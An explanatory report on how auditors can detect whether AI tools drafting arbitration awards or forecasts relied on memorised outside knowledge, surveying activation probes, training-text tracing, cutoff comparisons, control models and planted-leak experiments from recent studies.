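Prompting a model to correct itself can also remove the obvious signs of leakage before the subtle ones. In another of Zhang, Chen and Stadie's examples, a model had to rank five health-care shares as of December 1, 2019, and ranked them perfectly. Its reasons mentioned Covid-19 and Moderna's vaccine, and the leakage rate was 56%. After a review step with instructions to drop leaked claims, the rate fell to 31%, but the ranking remained nearly perfect. One surviving claim, that Moderna's shares traded at about $100, looked harmless, but a search dated it to January 2020.

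The order of a drafting tool's actions can reveal more than the wording of its decision. If the tool searched the file for "six-day closure" before opening any document that mentioned six days, and neither the instructions nor the parties' summaries had already mentioned the figure, it must have come from somewhere else. This test works even in the agreement variant, where the notice later confirms the figure. It fails if the tool received the whole file in one prompt, because the notice was then available from the start.

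### Examining the activations

Someone who holds the weights can look for signs of memory while the model writes. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, compute two scores for each word of an answer. The external context score looks at the passages that an attention head focuses on and measures how similar their activations are to those of the word being written. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block, which adds associations from training, changes the model's prediction of the next word. The detector combines them:

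H = α ΣP − β ΣE

P is the parametric score, summed over selected layers, and E is the context score, summed over selected heads. The positive numbers α and β are their weights. A high H means that the model relied heavily on stored associations and little on the documents.

The researchers tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using answers that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to the documents. A version that scores longer chunks of text reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.82 on one dataset and 0.74 to 0.84 on another. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty answer above a randomly chosen sound one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the first dataset, this version beat the best earlier method by only about 0.02.

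Such a detector could help an operator decide which findings to check, but it is too unreliable to settle a dispute about one sentence. It also looks for unsupported or contradictory statements, which the auditor can often find by reading the file. In the agreement variant, "the port closed for 6 days" would count as faithful. Sun, Zang and colleagues found that when a model had already learned the true answer, it used the documents more effectively and its feed-forward blocks added less than when it hallucinated. The detector may therefore be especially unlikely to flag familiar facts. *SEReDeEP* (2025) and *InterpDetect* (2025) build on the same two scores and may share this weakness.

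*Probing for Knowledge Attribution* comes closer to the auditor's question because its classifier predicts where an answer came from, not whether it is right. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia passages in which the model could get a name only from memory or only from the passage. They deleted names the model already knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in names it did not know. The classifier learned to distinguish the two cases using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

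Classifiers using the model's activations scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65, so the activations added a lot, although some of the result could come from the wording. When the text deliberately conflicted with the model's memory, the score fell to between 0.77 and 0.81. When the correct answer appeared in an otherwise irrelevant passage, the simpler of two classifiers scored 0.72 and the more complex one 0.54, which is close to guessing.

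In the agreement variant, where the passage and the model's memory both contained the answer, the classifier attributed 87% of answers to the passage. This suggests that models usually take a fact from the passage even when they could have recalled it. But nobody knows the true source of those answers, so the 87% doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy on them. The researchers also left numbers and dates out of the training examples, so the classifier wasn't trained on facts such as a 6-day closure. They say the method still needs testing on legal text, and each model needs its own classifier.

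### Searching the training text

The auditor could also look for the fact in the model's training text, if the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each word in an answer, the software finds the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in the training text, then keeps only the sequences that are not part of longer ones. It displays these sequences with the documents that contain them. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an answer about the singer Celine Dion matches the training text in fragments such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

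The exact matches show that the words occur in the training text, but not that the model learned the fact from those documents or used it in this answer. A phrase such as "closed for 6 days" will occur in many documents about other ports. If the model restates a newspaper report in its own words, there may be no match.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. For passages of more than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of the method they compared it with. The new names broke the matching text into short fragments that many documents share. An award that paraphrases press coverage would break up the match in the same way.

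*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's moral judgments and found that the matching phrases were mostly in the surrounding reasoning. The conclusion of an award may likewise have few matches, so the auditor should also check the trace and the findings of fact.

Other methods try to identify the training examples or parts of the network that influenced an answer, even when the answer doesn't repeat the wording of the training text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a comparison in which these two approaches gave different explanations for the same prediction. Further training on the examples that seemed most influential also worked no better than training on randomly chosen ones. These results make the methods poor evidence about a single award.

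Searching the full training text for the port and the storm would be more useful than searching for the award's wording. If the text contains reports of a 6-day closure, the model could have learned the figure from them. If a thorough search, covering other languages and names for the port, finds no mention of the closure, memory is an unlikely explanation. This is one of the few ways to show that a model probably did not rely on memory, but it is impossible for most leading models because their developers keep the training text secret.

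### What to record when the model decides

Most of these tests need information that the operator can easily save during drafting but may be unable to recover later. The operator should log at least the following.

| What to save | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and settings, including the random seed if there is one | Run the same model again |
| The full prompt, with every instruction and document in its original order | Change one passage and keep everything else the same |
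| Every search, its results and the time of each step | Find outside pages, and see whether a figure appeared before its source |
| All drafts, summaries and reasoning traces | Find where an unsupported fact first entered |
| The probability of each word in the findings, if available | Check that a rerun matches the original model |
| The arbitrator's edits | Separate what the arbitrator added from what the model wrote |

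A provider may withdraw a hosted model before anyone challenges the award, so the operator should run the closed-book, removal and renaming tests several times each on the decisive findings at the time of drafting, and save the results. An operator using a downloadable model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

The arbitrator should not see the results of the closed-book test, because they may contain the 6 days that the record excludes. The operator could have someone else run the test and seal the results until a party challenges the award. Alternatively, the operator could show the results to both parties before the arbitrator decides, so that the buyer can answer the press reports.

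## Detecting leakage across many decisions

An arbitration provider that keeps the files and drafts of several hundred cases can look for patterns that no single award reveals. One correct finding of a 6-day closure could come from memory, a careful reading of the file or a lucky guess. If a tool consistently does better on disputes that made the news than on ones that didn't, luck is an unlikely explanation. But this result is a rate for the whole set and does not identify which awards were affected, so a losing party could not use it to show that outside knowledge affected its own case.

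To measure the rate of leakage, the auditor needs to know how the tool would have performed without outside knowledge. Researchers have studied this mostly with forecasts, because each forecast event has a date and an outcome that anyone can check.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

In a backtest, a researcher asks a model to predict past events as if it were answering on an earlier date. The usual check for leakage compares the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the model does better on the earlier events, the researcher suspects it remembered the outcomes.

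Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this check where leakage was impossible. They tested five leading models on yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using only events that happened at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They scored each model by subtracting its squared error from that of a crowd forecast made before the event, so a higher score means the model did better relative to the crowd. They then compared the older half of each model's questions with the newer half. Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so an auditor using this check would have wrongly concluded that all four remembered outcomes.

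The likely cause is legitimate recent knowledge, which Zhang and Stadie call recency. A model whose training ended in December knows the background to January's events, but by the following autumn its knowledge is out of date. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed only because its cutoff was so late that its questions covered a few months. When they limited all five models to those months, no gap exceeded 0.017 and none was significant.

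A score on past events combines skill, recency and leakage, and both recency and leakage depend on the cutoff. So some of the advantage that Li and colleagues still found after telling models to ignore later facts may have come from recency.

The check can also miss exposure. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models with different cutoffs on them. The models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average. When the models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others. Both tests used the same kind of source, so the absence of a drop does not show that a model never saw the material.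 A tool might likewise recall a port closure when a question resembles a news report but not when it resembles a pleading.

### What the scores cannot determine

Zhang and Stadie prove that the problem is not a shortage of questions. Let m be the model's average squared error on events before its cutoff, and m₀ the error the same model would have made with legitimate knowledge only. The inflation is

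B = m₀ − m

They prove in four steps that the forecasts, outcomes, dates and crowd forecasts are compatible with every value of B from 0 to 1 − m.

1. After the cutoff nothing can have leaked, so the observed error is the honest error.
2. Before the cutoff, the observed error is the honest error minus the leak. The auditor knows only the result of this subtraction.
3. Honest error can change over time in any way because of recency, so the error after the cutoff does not fix the honest error before it.
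4. A squared error cannot exceed 1, and the theorem assumes that leakage never makes forecasts worse on average. The honest error can therefore be anything from m to 1.

If the observed error is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions makes the error estimate more precise but does not narrow this range.

An auditor can reasonably rule out the largest values of inflation. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, so if the model would have done at least that well without leakage, the inflation is at most 0.10. This limit depends on an assumption from outside the data, and it still allows an inflation of zero. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a model is free of leakage either. Its error without leakage might have been 0.22 on the earlier questions and 0.18 on the later ones, with leakage hiding the difference by lowering the earlier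 error by 0.04.

### How much a partial memory is worth

To describe how a leak changes a forecast, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) P_honest + w Y

Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the fraction of the distance covered. The remaining error is (1 − w)² times the honest error b₀, so the model gains

b₀ w(2 − w)

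Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens. The honest error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Share of the distance, w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a model's forecast for an event that happened moves halfway to the truth, from 30% to 65%, its squared error falls by three quarters as much as it would with perfect memory, and 65% still looks like ordinary judgement. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, the squared error would have been only 0.01, so even perfect memory could reduce it by no more than that. Leakage therefore inflates scores most where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, and a single average rate can hide a large effect on a few questions.

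The 75% result comes from squaring the error, and most awards are not probabilities. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, Zhang and Stadie give the gain as w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of success without a remembered solution and w is now the chance that the model reproduces one. If a tool would decide 60% of disputes correctly from the record and remembers the answer in a quarter of them, its success rate rises by 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percentage points, and the whole gain still comes from disputes it would otherwise get wrong.

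### Three ways to find the missing reference

The scores alone cannot give the honest error, so the auditor needs another source of information about it. Zhang and Stadie propose two methods that measure leakage and one that only detects it.

**A jump at the cutoff.** Without leakage, a model's accuracy should change gradually from month to month, but its memory of outcomes stops at the training cutoff. If the error is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.17 just after, the 0.03 jump is the leakage at that point. The auditor needs an accurate cutoff date and enough questions close to it. Measuring leakage on events from years earlier requires a further assumption about how error without leakage changes over time. When this was tried on programming problems, the estimated correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve used.

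The auditor gives the same questions to a second model, the control, that cannot have learned any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.12 on questions from before its training cutoff to 0.18 on later ones, while the control's rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The control's increase of 0.04 reflects recency and harder questions, and the remaining 0.02 of the audited model's increase is leakage. The audited model's corrected error on the earlier questions is therefore 0.14. The control may be less skilled, but its performance must change over time as the audited model's would without leakage. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge leads the auditor to overstate the leak.

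**Paraphrased questions.** The auditor asks each question in several wordings and averages the model's probabilities. Among events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 65%, about 65% happen. A model that has partly memorized the outcomes gives them probabilities that are too cautious, so more than 65% of the events it rates at 65% happen. This pattern shows that there is leakage but not how much. It disappears when memory is perfect, because everything the model rates as certain then happens. Language models are usually overconfident, which produces the opposite pattern, so the auditor first has to correct their probabilities using questions that cannot have leaked. On real forecasts from Qwen3.5, the result depended on the correction method, and Zhang and Stadie use this test only as a secondary check.

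### Testing the methods on planted leaks

Nobody knows the true size of the leak in a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. Both copies gained recent knowledge, but one received documents that stated the outcomes, while the other received the same documents without the outcomes. Across 988 questions, they randomly varied the number of documents that revealed the outcome from 0 to 64.

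The leak had no measurable effect on questions without such documents. Its effect grew steadily with the number of documents, from about 0.01 with one to 0.063 with 64. At that highest number, the fifth of questions that were hardest for the clean copy gained about 13 times as much as the easiest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of ten groups but were clearly too high for the hardest questions, so the formula is only a useful approximation.

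The test for a jump also worked. It found a jump of 0.052 at the right date for the contaminated copy and one of 0.012 for the clean copy, which could be chance. But the true average gain on the affected questions was 0.024, about half the jump. Part of the difference arose because the outcome was "no" in 83% of the planted documents, so the contaminated copy learned to say "no" more often. This did little harm on earlier questions, where "no" was usually right, but more on later ones, where it was right less often. A jump thus measures all the effects of the leaked text around the cutoff, including worse performance on questions whose answers never leaked.

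These experiments continued the training of one existing model. For evidence from initial training, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions into the training text a known number of times. Inserting a question sixteen times raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The questions have no dates, so they cannot be used to test whether a method separates leakage from recency.

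### Results for leading models

The researchers first looked for a jump at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, and found no significant one. They then used GPT-5 as the control for five models, including Qwen3.5, that had all scored better on older questions. After the correction, none showed significant leakage. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055. The increase is consistent with the warning about weak controls, although neither estimate was significant.

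These results don't rule out modest leaks. The first comparison could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model. The deliberately contaminated copy of Qwen had a jump of 0.052, so a model with as much leakage could have passed.

Zhang and Stadie used a stronger control, comparing GPT-5.5's answers about past events with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. These forecasts were submitted to ForecastBench before the events happened, so they cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its documented cutoff in December 2025, with a margin of error from 0.057 to 0.124. This is reasonably good evidence of some leakage, although only 60 questions came from before the cutoff and comparisons at dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. The first comparison had found a drop of only 0.034 for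 GPT-5.5, possibly because its controls, with cutoffs in January 2026, had memorized the same outcomes.

Programming problems gave a clearer result. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores each fell about 9 percentage points more than the controls' at the model's own cutoff, with no significant extra drop at other dates. Each problem had a publication date, and the models' developers could easily have collected published solutions from the web.

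### Two large shifts behind a small change

Fact-checking is closer to adjudication than forecasting is, because the model judges whether a statement is true. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with verdicts from human fact-checkers. The model answered from its own knowledge, without evidence, first with the original claim and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders.

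| | Original claims | Masked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Share of true claims accepted | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Share of false claims rejected | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Hiding the names lowered accuracy by only 0.032 because two larger shifts mostly cancelled out. The model accepted about 238 fewer of the 819 true claims and rejected about 158 more of the 1,735 false ones, a net loss of about 80 correct verdicts. With the names hidden, it labeled nearly every claim false, and two-thirds of the claims were false. For example, it had labeled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 true with certainty, but labeled it false with equal certainty when the rapper and the country were unnamed.

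Masking also removes information that a fact-checker could legitimately use. One masked claim read that "[GPE_1]" had developed a vaccine against "[PERSON_1]", because the software had mistaken Covid-19 for a person. To distinguish the effect of losing such information from the effect of losing memorized facts, Lu and Setiawan gave the same claims to GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates 97.5% of them. Unlike Qwen, GPT-2-XL accepted more of the true claims after masking, 69% instead of 39%. They conclude that most of Qwen's decline came from losing memorized facts.

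GPT-2-XL is a poor control. With the names visible, it was right about 61% of the time, while always answering "false" would have scored 68%, so its reaction to placeholders is weak evidence of how a capable model without the memory would react. Comparing changes in confidence on true and false claims is more convincing. Masking lowered Qwen's confidence by 0.279 on true claims and 0.089 on false ones, so the model did not simply become more doubtful about everything. A second recent model, phi-4, showed much the same pattern, while GPT-2-XL's confidence changed almost equally on both kinds of claim. Even this comparison does not separate memory of the outcome from legitimate knowledge of the period before the claim, such as who Kanye West was and what he had announced.

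Lu and Setiawan also measured how much hindsight came from the documents. They tried to date every piece of evidence supplied with the AVeriTeC claims, then compared the full set with only the evidence known to predate each claim. Qwen's accuracy was 78.2% with the earlier evidence and 84.4% with the full set. For more than half the claims they could find no earlier evidence, so much of the gain came from having any evidence to use. Where both sets contained evidence, the gain was 3.1 points. An auditor of a forecasting tool would need to check the dates in the record as well as the model's memory.

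### What changes in adjudication

When a model must reason only from a closed record, its training cutoff does not determine what it may use, but the cutoff still identifies disputes the model cannot have read about. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) used it this way on published court decisions from five countries, which nine models had to classify, for instance by type of court or subject. All nine were slightly less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. If memory caused the drop, it should have been largest for models whose training ended before 2025. The two models known to meet this condition lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, well within the range of the others. Ovcharov concludes that the test limits how much memorisation could have occurred but does not rule it out, which is consistent with Zhang and Stadie's theorem.

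Published decisions are also weak test material because their text may give away the answer. A program that only searched for the names of the possible labels classified 96% of the Dutch documents correctly by type. After Ovcharov masked those names, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that models predicting UK employment tribunal outcomes also relied on such clues in texts written after the event. Models trained without the clues did almost as well. An arbitration provider should therefore test its tool on the parties' original submissions, because arbitrators already know who won when they summarise the facts in a decision.

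The known outcome is harder to replace. One option is to use a human adjudicator's decision. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) did this for 259 disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market whose disputes go to a separate system called UMA. Three of the five models agreed with UMA's final decisions 88–90% of the time. This agreement shows how well the models reproduce the adjudicator's decisions, but an adjudicator can be wrong, and a model may have read about a published decision.

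What actually happened can be the wrong standard for scoring awards. In the conflict variant, if the press reports are right, a tool that relies on them gains a point when the provider scores awards against what happened, but loses one when the provider scores them against what the record supports. In the agreement variant, leakage helps by either standard because it protects the tool from misreading the notice. Zhang and Stadie's theorem assumes that leakage never makes the average score worse, which does not hold for a closed record. In a set of 100 disputes, for example, the tool's memory might correct 10 awards and spoil 10 others, leaving the score unchanged even though 20 awards depended on outside knowledge.

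### References that could work for awards

A provider can check for leakage without knowing the true outcomes by removing details that could help the model recall a case and counting how many awards change. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the correct summary of a court's ruling in 5,314 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the test after a smaller model had replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones. The F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, but 12% of the answers changed. Arvin considers the small fall suggestive, though not conclusive, evidence against memorisation. The changed answers may reflect memory or sensitivity to wording, since even an extra space in a prompt can alter a model's response.

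To separate the effect of recognising a case from the effect of rewording it, the provider could make two invented versions of every file, with different names and shifted dates but the same facts. Comparing the awards in the two invented versions shows how often rewording alone changes an award. If 10% of awards change between the real file and an invented one, and 8% change between the two invented ones, about 2% of awards probably depend on recognising the case. With 200 files that is four awards, which could easily be chance, so the provider would need thousands of files or many repeated runs. It should also record which party each change favours, because changes in opposite directions would cancel in an average, as they did in the fact-checking test.

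This comparison can also reveal reliance on memory in the agreement variant if it covers many files, though renaming the port in one file usually changes nothing. If familiarity helps the tool reason from the notice, it will make slightly more mistakes on the invented files, as the models Tighidet and colleagues tested did. Because the facts are unchanged, any award that differs deserves a human check against the record. This check also avoids relying on the original arbitrator's decision.

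An older model whose training ended before any of the disputes could serve as a control. The provider would test it and the audited tool on disputes that the press covered and disputes it ignored. If the tool scores 6 points higher on the publicised disputes than on the others, and the older model scores 4 points higher, the estimated leak is 2 points. The older model can be less skilled, provided that both models would show the same gap if nothing had leaked. This may not hold, because publicised disputes tend to be larger and more complicated, and a weak model may struggle with them for that reason alone.

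Research on financial forecasts shows that both halves of this comparison are feasible. In *DatedGPT*, model versions that had seen later text earned 0.264 percentage points more return per standard deviation of their prediction signal than versions that had not. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead estimates how likely a model is to have memorised each outcome and tests whether its forecasts are more informative where that likelihood is high. Forecasts of companies' investment spending showed this pattern before the cutoff but not after it, though the later test was weak because the likelihood hardly varied after the cutoff. For arbitration, the amount of press coverage could replace that likelihood, and no cutoff date would be necessary.

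The provider can also test its audit by planting a leak, as Zhang and Stadie did. Using a downloadable model and invented disputes, it would train one copy of the model on fictitious press reports that give the length of each port closure, and another on the same reports without the length. If the audit cannot tell the copies apart, its failure to find leakage in the real tool is weak evidence that there is none.

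The American Arbitration Association has published early results for speed (20–25% faster) and cost (at least 35% lower) in documents-only construction disputes. Its human arbitrators check each draft, but an arbitrator who sees one file at a time cannot notice if drafts favour well-known contractors slightly more often than they should. The Association could, because it holds the files and the drafts, but it would probably need the parties' permission to reuse their confidential submissions for this.
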